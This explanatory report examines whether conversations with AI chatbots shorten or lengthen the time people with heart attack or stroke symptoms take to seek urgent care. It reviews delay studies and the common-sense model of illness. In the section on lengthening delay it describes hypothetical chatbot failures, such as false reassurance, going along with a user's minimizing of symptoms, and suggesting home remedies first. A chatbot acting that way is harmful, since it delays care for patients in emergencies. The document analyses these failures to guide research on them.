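# Whether AI health conversations shorten or lengthen delay in seeking urgent care

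## What counts as delay, and why a chatbot might change it

Prehospital delay is the time between the start of symptoms and arrival at a hospital. For heart attacks and strokes, this delay is often several hours, and many patients spend most of it at home, trying to work out what is wrong and whether to call for help. They may ask a spouse, call a nurse line or look up the symptom. Many now also ask a chatbot (a conversational system built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot). A chatbot is available at any hour and accepts descriptions in people's own words, so they may get its advice before any clinician knows about their symptoms.

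The question is whether the conversation brings people to care sooner or later, because earlier arrival gives doctors a chance to save heart muscle or brain. Sound advice from a chatbot on a written test case is easily mistaken for an answer, as is a volunteer's statement, after reading that advice, that he would go to hospital at once, but neither shows that a real patient arrived any earlier.

### Why the hours matter

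A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, begins when a blockage in a coronary artery cuts off the blood to part of the heart muscle. Muscle cells start to die 20 to 30 minutes later, according to *Unveiling the Determinants of Prehospital Delay in Patients With Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Doctors can reopen the artery with a clot-dissolving drug or a small balloon threaded in on a catheter, but this does not restore muscle that has already died.

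A much-cited estimate of the harm from waiting comes from a Dutch study described in the review *Current and Future Roles of Glycoprotein IIb–IIIa Inhibitors in Primary Angioplasty*. A research group in Zwolle studied 1,791 patients who had balloon treatment for STEMI, the type of heart attack in which a clot usually closes the artery completely. Each extra 30 minutes before treatment was associated with a 7.5% higher risk of death within a year. This increase is relative, so a patient whose risk was 6% would face about 6.5% after another half hour. If the relation holds over longer waits, two more hours would raise the risk by about a third. The study was observational, and although the researchers adjusted for differences between patients treated sooner and later, such adjustment is never complete.

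In most strokes, called ischemic strokes, a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. *Time is brain—quantified* (Saver, 2006) combined published estimates of cell numbers, stroke size and stroke duration, and estimated that a typical large-vessel stroke destroys 1.9 million neurons a minute. The review *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports a pooled analysis of nine randomized trials, with 6,756 patients, that compared the clot-dissolving drug alteplase with placebo or no alteplase. Patients who got the drug within three hours had about 1.75 times the comparison group's odds of a good outcome. Between three and four and a half hours, the ratio fell to about 1.26. The added risk of a fatal brain bleed was similar however late patients got the drug, so those treated later took about the same risk for a smaller benefit.

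*Effect of Prehospital Time on Door‐to‐Computed Tomography Time in Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports that American guidelines recommend clot-dissolving drugs within 4.5 hours of the start of an ischemic stroke. The guidelines also allow mechanical removal of the clot for up to 24 hours in patients whose brain scans show that they could benefit.

Other emergencies leave different amounts of time for treatment. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and a patient can go into shock within hours without antibiotics and fluids. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat and fill the blood with acids. It tends to develop over a day or so and can kill without insulin and fluids. Both can look like flu or a stomach bug at first, so it is hard for anyone to give the right advice from a description alone.

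In heart attack care, delays by the medical system have fallen, while delays by patients have stayed the same for decades, according to *The Determinants of Delays and Their Impact on Clinical End Points*, a single-center study of STEMI patients. Patient delay is often the largest component of the total time without blood flow, according to the review *The Irreversible March of Time*. A chatbot could plausibly change this delay.

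### Where the time goes

Researchers usually divide prehospital delay into three parts, as Hellström Ängerud, Thylén and colleagues (2016) do in *Symptoms and delay times during myocardial infarction in 694 patients*. The first, decision time, runs from the start of symptoms to the decision to seek professional help. The second runs from that decision to the first medical contact, which may be a phone call. The third runs from first contact to arrival at the hospital and includes transport.

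*Pre-hospital delay in patients with first time myocardial infarction* (Nilsson, Mooe and colleagues, 2016) followed 265 people in a thinly populated region of northern Sweden. The median total delay was 5.1 hours. Although some patients lived more than 200 kilometers from the hospital, the median time they took to decide to call for help was 3.1 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for transport. Only about 36% of the patients suspected a heart attack at the time.

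The two parts add up to 4.3 hours rather than 5.1, partly because the medians of parts do not necessarily add up to the median of the total, and partly because the researchers could time the parts only for 200 patients who came by ambulance. "Decision time" ended at the call to the ambulance service, so it included any time a patient first spent ringing a nurse line or sitting in a general practitioner's waiting room. The 3.1 hours therefore overstates how long people took to decide.

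Many patients did go elsewhere first: some 52% initially contacted primary care, in person or by phone, and their median total delay was 8.7 hours. Going to primary care first may have lengthened the delay, but these patients also had milder pain on average (5.1 against 6.3 on a ten-point scale), and fewer of them had a STEMI (26% against 49%). Vague symptoms could lead someone to contact a general practitioner first and also to seek urgent care late. For the same reason, if people who consult a chatbot first arrive late, the chatbot may not be the cause.

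Relatives and friends also matter. Roughly 23% of the Swedish patients had taken advice from one of them, which researchers call lay consultation, and a relative or friend had contacted medical care for about 30%.

Figures from other places vary widely, partly because studies measure delay to different endpoints. Lv and colleagues measured it up to hospital arrival for 260 heart attack patients at one hospital in Yanji, in northeastern China. Akhter, Ul Abedin and colleagues (2026), in *Pre‐Hospital Delay in STEMI*, reviewed studies from many countries but ended "pre-hospital delay" at the first assessment by staff who could record and read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Hellström Ängerud and colleagues counted a call to a telephone nurse as the end of the delay. Buque, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Delays in the Stroke Care Pathway in a Low-Income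 Setting*, reviewed the records of 59 stroke patients at the central hospital in Maputo, Mozambique.

| Study | Patients | Clock stops at | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson and colleagues | 265 first heart attacks, Sweden | Hospital admission | 5.1 hours |
| Hellström Ängerud and colleagues | 694 heart attacks, Sweden | First contact, including phone | 1 h 15 min without diabetes, 2 h 24 min with it |
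| Lv and colleagues | 260 heart attacks, China | Hospital arrival | 4.67 hours |
| Akhter and colleagues | Review of STEMI studies | First assessment by staff with an ECG | Typically 1 to 2 hours in high-income countries, often over 5 hours in poorer ones |
| Buque and colleagues | 59 strokes, Mozambique | Hospital arrival | 10.6 hours |

Measured delay also depends on which patients a study includes. Lv and colleagues compare their 4.67 hours with 2.17 hours in another Chinese study, but note that the other study admitted only patients who had sought treatment within 24 hours of onset. Such a rule lowers the median by excluding the slowest patients. They also cite medians of 2.2 hours for Australia and New Zealand, 4 hours for Argentina and Brazil and 11.5 hours for Bangladesh. A claim that chatbot users arrive "in three hours" would mean little without the start point, the end point and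 the rule for who was in the sample.

### Names for the intervals

Safer, Tharps and colleagues (1979), in *Determinants of three stages of delay in seeking care*, questioned people who had come to the clinics of an inner-city hospital with a new complaint. They divided the patient's share of the delay into three stages. Appraisal delay is the time a person takes to judge that a symptom is a sign of illness. Illness delay runs from that judgment to the decision to get professional care, and utilization delay runs from that decision to the visit. Different factors predicted the length of each stage. For example, people who worried about the cost of treatment had a longer utilization delay. Safer and colleagues concluded that a single figure for total delay has limited value, because it mixes processes with different causes.

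Patients in the study who had not read about their symptom had a short appraisal delay. Reading may have slowed the others down. It is just as likely that patients in severe pain had no reason to read, while those with puzzling symptoms both read more and waited longer. The study relied on patients' memories and cannot show which explanation is right.

Andersen, Cacioppo and Roberts extended the scheme in 1995 with their General Model of Total Patient Delay. They kept appraisal and illness delay but split the last stage in two. Behavioral delay runs from deciding that an illness needs medical care to deciding to act on it, so it covers people who know they should go but still don't. Scheduling delay runs from the decision to act to the appointment. They also added treatment delay, which runs from the first appointment to the start of treatment.

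Walter, Webster and colleagues (2012), in *The Andersen Model of Total Patient Delay*, reviewed how well these stages match what patients go through. They screened more than 13,000 abstracts and found eight cancer studies that had used the model. The evidence for appraisal delay was strong. Illness delay was hard to distinguish from appraisal delay, because some people see a doctor while they still think the symptom is harmless, and others know at once that a lump is serious. There was little evidence for behavioral delay as a separate stage, which counts against the common belief that people wait mainly out of denial.

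Walter and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler scheme, the model of pathways to treatment. Its appraisal interval runs from noticing a bodily change to seeing a reason to discuss it with a professional. Its help-seeking interval runs from there to the first consultation. A diagnostic interval and a pre-treatment interval follow. The team preferred "interval" to "delay" because "delay" implies blame and is often inaccurate, since some patients hardly wait at all. People can also move backward in the model, for example by consulting a professional, going home reassured and then appraising the symptom again.

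For an emergency, decision time corresponds roughly to the appraisal interval, and most chatbot conversations about symptoms would fall within it. *I never thought to bring them up to the doctor*, a study of late diagnosis in young adults with cancer, places online searches and conversations with other people in this interval, and talking to a chatbot resembles both. The stage models are more useful for identifying when such a conversation happens than for explaining how it might change a person's mind. Theories such as Howard Leventhal's common-sense model, which describes how people picture an illness, deal with that question.

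### Why delay is hard to time

Every figure so far depends on knowing when the symptoms began, which is often unclear. Heart attack symptoms can build gradually or come and go, though people expect them to start suddenly and persist. In the study by Hellström Ängerud and colleagues, about a quarter of patients said their pain came and went. The same paper cites earlier research in which 65% of patients with a heart attack or a closely related condition had a slow onset, with mild symptoms that built up gradually or stopped and started. In the study by Nilsson and colleagues, 29% of patients had had repeated bouts of angina, chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart, in the two weeks before admission. Their delay could be counted from the first bout or from the last.

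Nurses in that study asked patients how far off the stated onset might be. Most gave a firm time, but one in five was unsure by two hours or more, and two hours is also the cutoff for a "long" delay. Onset is also hard to establish for stroke patients who wake up with symptoms or cannot speak. In Maputo, 20% of the patients had no recorded onset time. The data also leave out people who died before anyone could question them. Nilsson and colleagues excluded patients who had died, and Hellström Ängerud and colleagues enrolled only those who were stable within a day of admission.

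The skewed distribution of delay causes a separate problem. Most people arrive within hours, but a minority take days. In northern Sweden, the median delay was 5.1 hours, but the interquartile range (the gap between the times by which a quarter and three quarters of patients had arrived) was 18.1 hours. Fewer than 20% arrived within two hours, so the lower end of that range was at least two hours and the upper end at least 20. A quarter of patients therefore took 20 hours or more.

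With a tail like this, a chatbot can change the mean delay without changing the median, or change the median while barely changing the mean. In an invented example, seven patients arrive after 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 12 and 48 hours, so their median delay is 3 hours and their mean is 10.4. If a chatbot persuades the slowest patient to come in after 24 hours instead of 48, the mean falls to 6.9 hours and the median does not change. If it instead brings the 3-hour patient in after 2 hours, the median falls to 2 hours and the mean barely changes. The second change could help a stroke patient far more, because an hour saved inside the treatment window matters more than a day saved outside it. A study that reports only the mean, only the median, or only the share of patients above some cutoff can miss a real effect or make a small one look large.

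### One evening with chest discomfort

Suppose a man in his sixties feels tightness in his chest that turns out to be a heart attack.

| Time | What happens | What he, or someone else, might ask a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30 | Tightness on the stairs, gone in ten minutes | Is a tight chest on the stairs normal at my age? |
| 20:00 | It returns while he is sitting, with some nausea; he takes an antacid | What helps heartburn after a heavy dinner? |
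| 21:15 | He tells his wife | She describes his symptoms on her own phone |
| 22:15 | The pain spreads to his left arm and he decides to get help | Should I call an ambulance or drive? |
| 22:25 | He calls the emergency number | |
| 22:40 | The ambulance crew arrives and records an ECG | |
| 23:25 | He reaches the hospital | |

His prehospital delay is 4 hours 55 minutes if counted from the stairs, or 3 hours 25 minutes if counted from when the pain came back. His decision time is 3 hours 45 minutes or 2 hours 15 minutes, respectively, and the time after the decision is 70 minutes either way.

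A conversation at 20:00 could change the delay most. If the chatbot considers causes other than heartburn and tells him to call an ambulance, and he does so immediately, he could be in hospital soon after nine. If it suggests antacids and he goes to bed, he may not arrive until morning. At 18:30 the symptom has already gone, and a useful answer would include safety-netting, which means telling a person which changes should make them seek care at once. By 22:15 he has decided to seek care. A good answer could still persuade him to call an ambulance instead of driving, but ten minutes spent typing would add ten minutes to the delay.

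Whether or not anyone designed it to, the chatbot is doing triage here, which means sorting cases by how soon and where they need care. Hospitals triage patients when they arrive. The emergency department in Maputo uses the Manchester Triage System, which gives each patient one of five colors by urgency, and it marked 34 of the 59 stroke patients red, the most urgent. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs, as when a chatbot tells the man with the returning chest pain to see his doctor next week. Over-triage is the opposite error, such as sending someone with a pulled muscle to the emergency room. It costs money and crowds the waiting room, and a person who has made one unnecessary trip may hesitate to go again.

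Under-triage does not always lengthen delay, because the effect of advice depends on what the person would have done without it. Telling a man having a heart attack to see his doctor tomorrow is under-triage, but it would shorten the delay if he had planned to ignore the pain for a week. Correct advice saves no time for someone who was already about to call for help. A test of advice can count triage errors, but showing a change in delay requires a comparison with people who did not have the conversation.

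### How many people ask

A quarter of American adults say they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% say they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people in late June of that year. In all, 34% used chatbots for at least one of the eight health reasons Pew listed.

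The companies' own counts are larger, but they define health questions more broadly. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users does so in a given week. These questions include insurance claims and billing as well as symptoms such as chest pain. OpenAI also found that seven in ten American health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Because 15 of the day's 24 hours fall outside that window, the figure overstates the tilt toward the evening. There is probably still some tilt, since people sleep through many of those hours.

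Microsoft has published better evidence on what people ask and when. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 by what the user wanted. Nearly one in five dealt with personal symptoms or conditions, and the largest topic in that group, at about a third, was making sense of new or unexpected symptoms. Another 40% sought general information, though some of those users may have had a personal concern they didn't mention. Personal questions about symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. People also ask about symptoms and conditions at twice the rate on phones as on desktop computers, according to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*.

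None of these sources shows how many of the conversations were about emergencies. Costa-Gomes and colleagues could see what people asked but not whether they then sought care. Users' own reports of what they did next are separate evidence and have their own weaknesses.

Younger adults are more likely than older ones to ask a chatbot about health, but less likely to be having a heart attack. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those 65 and over, while the average heart attack patient in northern Sweden was 68. Diabetic ketoacidosis, however, is fairly common among the young. Someone else may also ask on the patient's behalf. In the Copilot data, one in seven personal questions about symptoms and conditions concerned another person, such as a child, a partner or an aging parent.

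## Predicting how a conversation could change the decision to seek help

The psychologist Howard Leventhal and his colleagues developed the common-sense model over more than 50 years, beginning with a study of how people responded to the 1957 flu pandemic. Its main claim is that people act on their own picture of an illness, medically correct or not, and revise that picture as events unfold. Leventhal, Phillips and Burns (2016) describe a recent version in *Modelling Management of Chronic Illness in Everyday Life*.

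If the model is right, a chatbot affects how long a person waits to seek care by changing that picture or what the person plans to do about it. One can then predict which answers should bring people to care sooner and which should keep them at home.

### From a sensation to a decision

The process starts when people notice a sensation, such as pain or shortness of breath, that doesn't fit the rough sense of their normal state they have built up over years. They also have prototypes of illnesses, which are mental averages of what each illness is like, based on their own past illnesses, what they have seen in relatives and friends, and the media. They compare the new sensation with these prototypes, often unconsciously, and the closest match becomes their working explanation.

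That explanation has five parts. The man whose chest feels tight after dinner would fill them in very differently depending on which prototype he matched the feeling to.

| Part of the picture | Question it answers | If he thinks of heartburn | If he thinks of a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | What is it? | Acid from the stomach | A blocked artery |
| Cause | What brought it on? | A heavy dinner | Years of smoking |
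| Timeline | How long will it last? | An hour or two | Until someone treats it |
| Consequences | What will it do to me? | A bad night | Lasting damage or death |
| Control | What will help? | An antacid | A hospital |

The parts of this picture tend to form together. Once he decides he has heartburn, he draws on his memory of it to judge how long it will last and what will relieve it. He has a similar picture of each action he could take. For example, he might expect calling an ambulance to bring fast treatment, or a fuss in front of the neighbors.

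The thought of a heart attack gives him a reason to act, but it also frightens him, and he may cope with the fear by looking for a more comforting explanation.

He then acts, checks the result and revises the picture. Leventhal and colleagues compare this step to Bayesian updating, a way of adjusting the probability of an explanation as new evidence comes in. People don't do this calculation explicitly, but an example with invented numbers shows how a wrong expectation can make weak evidence look like proof. Suppose he gives a heart attack a 20% chance and heartburn 80%, then takes an antacid and feels better within half an hour. Suppose heartburn eases that soon after an antacid 70% of the time, while heart attack pain happens to ease over the same period 25% of the time. The chance of a heart attack, given the relief, is 0.2 × 0.25 divided by (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 8%, which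 is still far too high to ignore. But if he believes that heart attack pain never eases, he will replace the 25% with zero, and the relief will seem to rule out a heart attack.

People can also accept a medical fact in general without applying it to themselves. Leventhal and colleagues describe a study of 165 patients with high blood pressure in which 80% agreed that people can't tell when their blood pressure is up, yet 92% believed they could tell when their own was. A chatbot user could likewise agree that heart attacks are sometimes mild but still be sure his own mild pain is something else.

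### Rules of thumb

Most symptoms are minor and soon go away, so people first assume that a new one will too. They tend to seek care when it lasts longer, hurts more or disrupts more than a minor illness should. Cameron, Leventhal and Leventhal (1995) tested this in *Seeking medical care in response to symptoms and life stress*, a year-long study of people aged 43 to 92 that matched 111 people who sought care with 111 who did not. All the care seekers had symptoms, but only 33 of the others did. The care seekers' symptoms had lasted about ten days, compared with less than six for those 33, and they rated them as more disruptive (3.27 against 1.39 out of 5). The care seekers were also more likely to have named the problem (68% against 46%).

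Half of the care seekers had told someone about their symptoms and been advised to get care, compared with 9% of the 33. Advice from another person may therefore matter a good deal, although people with worse symptoms are also more likely to be told to see a doctor. Few of these illnesses could have been emergencies, since people had lived with them for days.

In the same study, people were less likely to seek care for an ambiguous symptom if something stressful had begun in the previous three weeks, because they attributed the symptom to the stress. If the stress had gone on for longer, they were more likely to seek care. People sought care for symptoms that clearly indicated disease whether the stress was recent or longer-lasting.

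*The impact of contextual cues* (1993), an experiment from the same period, supports the first of these findings. In it, 83 undergraduates read descriptions of a woman with symptoms of a heart attack, depression, an ulcer or flu. The researchers randomly varied what the descriptions said about her age and whether she was under stress. Mentioning stress made the students less likely to recognize the heart attack, regard it as serious and recommend medical care. Because the students were assigned at random, the mention of stress must have caused the difference, but they were judging a stranger on paper. A user who tells a chatbot about a terrible week at work gives it the same cue, and a tester could vary that cue to see whether the chatbot's advice also changes.

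Older people often put fatigue, breathlessness or swollen legs down to age, though all three can be signs of heart failure. Leventhal and colleagues point out that swollen feet don't seem connected to the heart. Mentioning age made no difference in the student experiment, but students may not attribute symptoms to age the way older people do with their own. The error is also more harmful late in life. According to Akhter and colleagues, the share of heart attack patients with atypical symptoms rises from 11% under the age of 55 to 51% over 85.

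People also judge a pain by its location, so pain in the upper abdomen suggests a stomach problem. They also consider whether they are the type of person who gets the illness. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. *Patient delay in seeking care for heart attack symptoms* (Finnegan, Meischke and Zapka, 2000) reports on 34 focus groups across the United States, in which women often described heart attacks as a male problem.

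### Evidence that the picture governs delay

Many people expect a heart attack to be unmistakable. In Zerwic's *Symptoms of acute myocardial infarction*, more than 88% of respondents from the general public expected the discomfort to reach at least 9 out of 10. Participants in Finnegan and colleagues' focus groups expected the sharp, crushing pain of heart attacks in films, but most heart attacks begin with vague discomfort that slowly builds.

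Several studies have tested whether patients take longer to reach care when their symptoms differ from what they expected. Johnson and King, in *Influence of expectations about symptoms on delay in seeking treatment*, found a mismatch in 74% of patients, who delayed significantly longer than the rest. Horne, James and colleagues (2000) interviewed 88 patients with a first heart attack for *Patients' interpretation of symptoms as a cause of delay in reaching hospital*. The symptoms these patients had most often expected were chest pain (76%), pain spreading to the arm or shoulder (34%) and collapse (26%). Their most common actual symptom was sweating or feeling feverish, which 78% had and almost none had expected. The 58% who reported a mismatch took an average of 9.3 hours to reach hospital, compared with 4.5 hours for the others. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, because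 the reported t value of 1.72 is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test.

Perry, Petrie and colleagues (2001) found a clearer relationship in *Symptom expectations and delay in acute myocardial infarction patients*. They asked 47 patients to rate from 0 to 10 how well their symptoms matched what they had expected. Patients who reported a closer match tended to seek help sooner, with a correlation of −0.45 between match and delay. The match accounted for about a fifth of the variation in delay, which is a lot for a single psychological measure. Upset stomach was one of the unexpected symptoms, as 38% of patients had it but only 17% had expected it.

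*Predictors of Delay in Seeking Health Care among Myocardial Infarction Patients* (Ghazawy, Seedhom and Mahfouz, 2015) reports the largest figure, based on interviews with 207 patients in Minia, Egypt. Only 24% had connected the pain with their heart. The others attributed it to a stomach problem, cramps, anger or a passing discomfort, or did not know the cause. After adjusting for other factors, the study found that patients who misread the pain had 8.98 times the odds of taking more than two hours to reach hospital. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 4 to 20, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

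Of the patients who misread the pain, 78% delayed more than two hours, compared with 33% of those who suspected their heart. Before any adjustment, a long delay was thus about 2.4 times as common among those who misread the pain. The odds ratio of 9 is much larger because long delays were common in both groups, so it does not mean that delay was nine times as common.

These studies measured the total time people took to reach hospital, but a person's beliefs should mainly affect how long they take to decide to get help. Garrido, Petrova and colleagues (2020) measured this decision time separately in *Recognizing a Heart Attack*, a study of 120 patients in Granada, Spain. Among patients who attributed their symptoms to the heart, 30% took more than an hour to decide, compared with 62% of those who did not.

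*Surviving to Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Sancassiani, Montisci and colleagues, 2021) is a review of 36 studies with 10,389 patients. In the 24 studies that dealt with how patients interpreted their symptoms, those who misjudged them generally delayed longer. The studies differed too much to pool, and only a few measured how long patients took to decide to seek help.

Almost all of this evidence comes from questioning survivors afterward, which weakens it. By then they knew they had had a heart attack and had talked to doctors about it. Someone who waited nine hours has a reason to remember that it didn't feel like a heart attack, and someone who called at once may remember being surer than he was. Questioning survivors also leaves out people who died, and Ghazawy and colleagues excluded anyone whose heart had stopped before admission. Severe symptoms could also make people both suspect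 their heart and act quickly. In Granada, patients who blamed their heart also rated their symptoms as more severe. The link between blaming the heart and deciding sooner was still statistically significant after adjustment for severity, but only barely (p = 0.047).

The studies also don't include people who had the same symptoms but turned out to be well, so they can't show how often a suspicion of heart trouble is wrong.

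*The Common Sense Model of Illness Self-Regulation*, a review that extends the model, calls for studies that recruit people when an illness begins and follow how their thinking changes. Garrido and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this during a heart attack, since questioning patients then could be impractical and even unethical. Chatbot logs may partly solve this problem, because a message records what a person thought when he sent it, before he learned the diagnosis.

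*Systematic review of frameworks used to conceptualise health pathways* notes that critics also complain that the model neglects people's surroundings. Of the patients in Minia who took more than two hours, 14% blamed the distance to hospital and 6% a lack of transport, neither of which a conversation about symptoms will change.

### Fear and denial

Early experiments by Leventhal's group suggest that a chatbot would need to do more than frighten people to get them to seek care. As Leventhal and colleagues recount, the group gave students either a strongly or a mildly frightening message about tetanus. Some students also got a plan for getting a tetanus shot, with a campus map that marked the health center and examples of walks between classes that passed it. The stronger message made students more likely to say they would act, but neither message led students to act without the plan. With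 the plan, both messages worked equally well. The plan alone was not enough either.

The students were healthy and had time to plan, so the result may not carry over to someone in pain. If it does, alarming language from a chatbot should raise the number of users who say they will seek care more than the number who actually go. Specific instructions, such as to call the emergency number now and unlock the front door, should then lead more users to get care than alarming language would.

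Fear during the heart attack itself seems to be associated with shorter delay. Albarqouni, von Eisenhart Rothe and colleagues studied 592 STEMI patients in Munich for *Frequency and covariates of fear of death during myocardial infarction* (2016). The 15% who had feared they would die had a median delay of 139 minutes, compared with 218 for the rest. The association held in men but not in women. Fearful patients also had stronger pain, which alone could have made them seek help sooner.

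The evidence for denial, the popular explanation for the opposite behavior, is weaker than its reputation suggests. For *Is denial a maladaptive coping mechanism which prolongs pre-hospital delay*, Fang, Albarqouni and colleagues (2016) gave an eight-item denial questionnaire to 533 patients from the same Munich project. The median delay was 216 minutes for patients with high scores and 200 minutes for those with low scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the 196 patients who delayed between 3 and 24 hours, high scorers took about 40 minutes longer. But the researchers chose that group after inspecting the delay curves, and selecting patients by how long they delayed is a poor way to find out what caused the delay.

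High scorers were less likely to recognize the symptoms as a heart attack (41% compared with 51%) and less likely to report severe pain. Their apparent denial may therefore partly reflect a milder heart attack that was harder to recognize. This distinction matters for a chatbot because new information can help someone who has misread a symptom, but someone who is avoiding the truth may not ask.

Alexithymia, a related trait, is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. Sancassiani and colleagues link it to longer delay and suggest that it may underlie several of the other psychological findings. People with this difficulty might benefit less from a chatbot because it relies only on their description.

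### How a conversation could shorten delay

Every prediction below depends on the conversation changing what the person believes about their symptoms, and on that change affecting what they do. Studies should therefore record users' beliefs before and after the conversation, so that if a study finds no effect on delay, researchers can tell which step failed. Researchers should also write down in advance which results would count against each route, because the model is flexible enough to explain almost any result after the fact.

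A chatbot could most directly change the decision to seek help by naming a serious cause. A man who thinks he has heartburn may not have considered his heart, and mentioning a heart attack would give him a different timeline, consequences and treatment to consider. The chatbot would not need to be certain. In a study of 315 patients summarized by Sancassiani and colleagues, the factor most strongly associated with early arrival was patients' belief that their symptoms *might* be a heart attack.

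A chatbot could also correct a person's expectations by explaining that heart attack pain can be mild, come and go, or feel like indigestion. This would change their prototype of a heart attack, and so how they interpret what happens next, including relief after an antacid. It should mostly help people whose symptoms don't fit the stereotype. However, the evidence from Granada suggests that a little knowledge may not be enough. Only the quarter of patients who knew the most heart attack symptoms did clearly better, with 28% waiting more than an hour, compared with an average of 60% in the other three quarters. A chatbot would at least give the information when the person needs it.

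Some people suspect an emergency and still hesitate to call for help. The focus groups run by Finnegan and colleagues suggested that patients need "permission" from family or health professionals before they act. A chatbot could give that permission by saying that ambulance crews would rather come to a false alarm than arrive too late, which would change how the person views calling for help rather than how they view the illness.

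The evidence for this route is mixed. Some studies reviewed by Sancassiani and colleagues found longer delays among patients who were embarrassed or didn't want to trouble anyone. But Garrido and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which such concerns were not consistently related to delay. Among the late arrivals in Minia, 10% said seeking help was unpleasant or embarrassing, while 39% had not thought the symptoms serious, so permission to seek help would probably help fewer people than a correct explanation of their symptoms.

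A chatbot could also prompt a bystander to act, for example by telling the user to fetch someone else in the house. Horne and colleagues found that patients whose symptoms didn't match their expectations were more likely to have someone else decide to call for help. A wife who sees her husband gray and sweating has information that he lacks, and she may be less inclined to attribute his symptoms to heartburn.

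| What the chatbot does | What changes in the person's picture | Interval that should shorten | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a serious cause | Identity, and the consequences that come with it | Decision time, before the person suspects an emergency | Users come to suspect an emergency but decide no sooner than similar people who don't |
| Corrects an expectation | The prototype used to judge identity | The same, mainly for people with atypical symptoms | People with textbook symptoms benefit just as much |
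| Gives permission to call | The expected consequences of calling | Decision time, after the person suspects an emergency | Adding permission to otherwise identical advice makes no difference |
| Prompts a bystander | The bystander's view of identity and consequences | Decision time, whoever makes the decision | People who are alone benefit just as much |

### How a conversation could lengthen delay

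False reassurance, which professionals also give, makes the consequences seem milder. In *Navigating critical time*, an interview study of heart attack patients and their companions, one patient described three days of severe chest pain, which a doctor dismissed as a stomach problem and treated with a syrup. Another left with sedatives after a doctor saw nothing wrong on his ECG. The pain came back as soon as he got outside, and he returned and was admitted. His case suggests that reassurance stops working when symptoms return, so it should do the most harm when they fade for a while.

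A plausible, harmless explanation for symptoms may be worse than general reassurance, because people can also use it to explain later symptoms. Someone who believes he has heartburn will tend to take returning pain for more heartburn. *Treatment-Seeking Delay Among Hispanic and Non-Hispanic Women with Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a woman who recalled a physician assistant telling her that her symptoms didn't fit a heart attack, partly because she wasn't sweating, and that he thought a gallbladder problem was more likely. Afterward she still did not think of her heart. A chatbot that listed the gallbladder first among several possibilities could have the same effect, even if it listed a heart attack further down.

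Users often blame a harmless cause before they ask for advice. Someone who asks what to take for heartburn has already decided what is wrong, and a chatbot that answers only that question leaves the diagnosis unexamined. Researchers can test how much such minimizing language changes the chatbot's advice. The common-sense model also predicts that the user will leave the conversation more confident in his explanation, even though he has learned nothing new about his symptoms.

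Suggesting home remedies changes how much control patients think they have over the illness, and trying the remedies takes time. Among the patients that Perry and colleagues studied, 81% had treated themselves before seeking care, and those who did took longer to reach hospital. In Minia, 67% of patients had resisted the pain by drinking milk or sugar water, massaging the chest, going to sleep or saying nothing about it. Their odds of a long delay were 4.61 times those of other patients after adjustment but 1.91 times before it, so the larger figure depends heavily on the statistical model.

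Many people already try remedies before seeking care, so a chatbot that suggests one may not add much delay. It could even shorten the delay for someone who would otherwise have waited all evening, by setting a limit such as calling an ambulance if the pain is still there in five minutes. For a suspected heart attack, the safer advice is still to call an ambulance before trying a remedy.

Repeatedly checking symptoms with a chatbot can delay a person's decision to seek help without making them believe anything false. Each new answer gives them something else to consider and may calm them enough to wait a little longer. Usage data can be misleading about this effect because people who delay longer have more time to send messages, so the number of messages will rise with the delay even if the messages do no harm. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by starting when a symptom gets worse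 and checking whether people who then consult the chatbot again call for help later than similar people who don't.

| What the chatbot does | What changes in the person's picture | Interval that should lengthen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives false reassurance | Consequences seem milder | Decision time, mainly while symptoms are fading | Reassured users seek care as soon as similar people who got no reassurance |
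| Offers a harmless label | Identity, with the timeline and remedy that come with it | Decision time, even after symptoms return or worsen | Users drop the label as soon as the symptoms change |
| Accepts the user's minimizing | Confidence in the existing identity rises | Decision time, before the person suspects an emergency | Users are no surer of their explanation afterward |
| Suggests home remedies first | Control seems possible at home | Decision time, by the length of the trial | Users spend no longer on remedies than similar people who didn't ask |
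| Invites repeated checking | Identity and consequences stay unsettled | Decision time, and sometimes the minutes between deciding and calling | After a symptom worsens, users who check again call as soon as those who don't |

A single answer can both encourage and discourage seeking urgent care, for example by mentioning a heart attack and then recommending an antacid. Users may also interpret the same answer differently. An average effect near zero could therefore mean that chatbots make no difference, or that they lead some people to seek care sooner and others to delay. To distinguish these possibilities, a study would have to report results separately for people who initially thought their symptoms had a harmless cause and people who were already worried.

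### One evening, two conversations

Without a chatbot, the man in the earlier example told his wife about the tightness at 21:15, called for help at 22:25 and reached the hospital at 23:25. Suppose that when the tightness returns at 20:00, he asks a chatbot what helps heartburn after a heavy dinner.

In one version, the chatbot asks what the discomfort feels like and whether he has had it before. He mentions the tightness on the stairs. The chatbot replies that chest tightness that comes on with effort and returns at rest can be a heart attack, even if the pain is mild or eases after an antacid. It tells him to call an ambulance now, adds that nobody will blame him for a false alarm, and asks whether anyone is with him. The identity of the problem has changed from heartburn to a possible heart attack. He no longer plans to use the antacid as a test, and his wife learns about the pain more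 than an hour earlier. She calls at 20:10. If the ambulance takes as long as before, he reaches the hospital at 21:10, 2 hours 15 minutes sooner.

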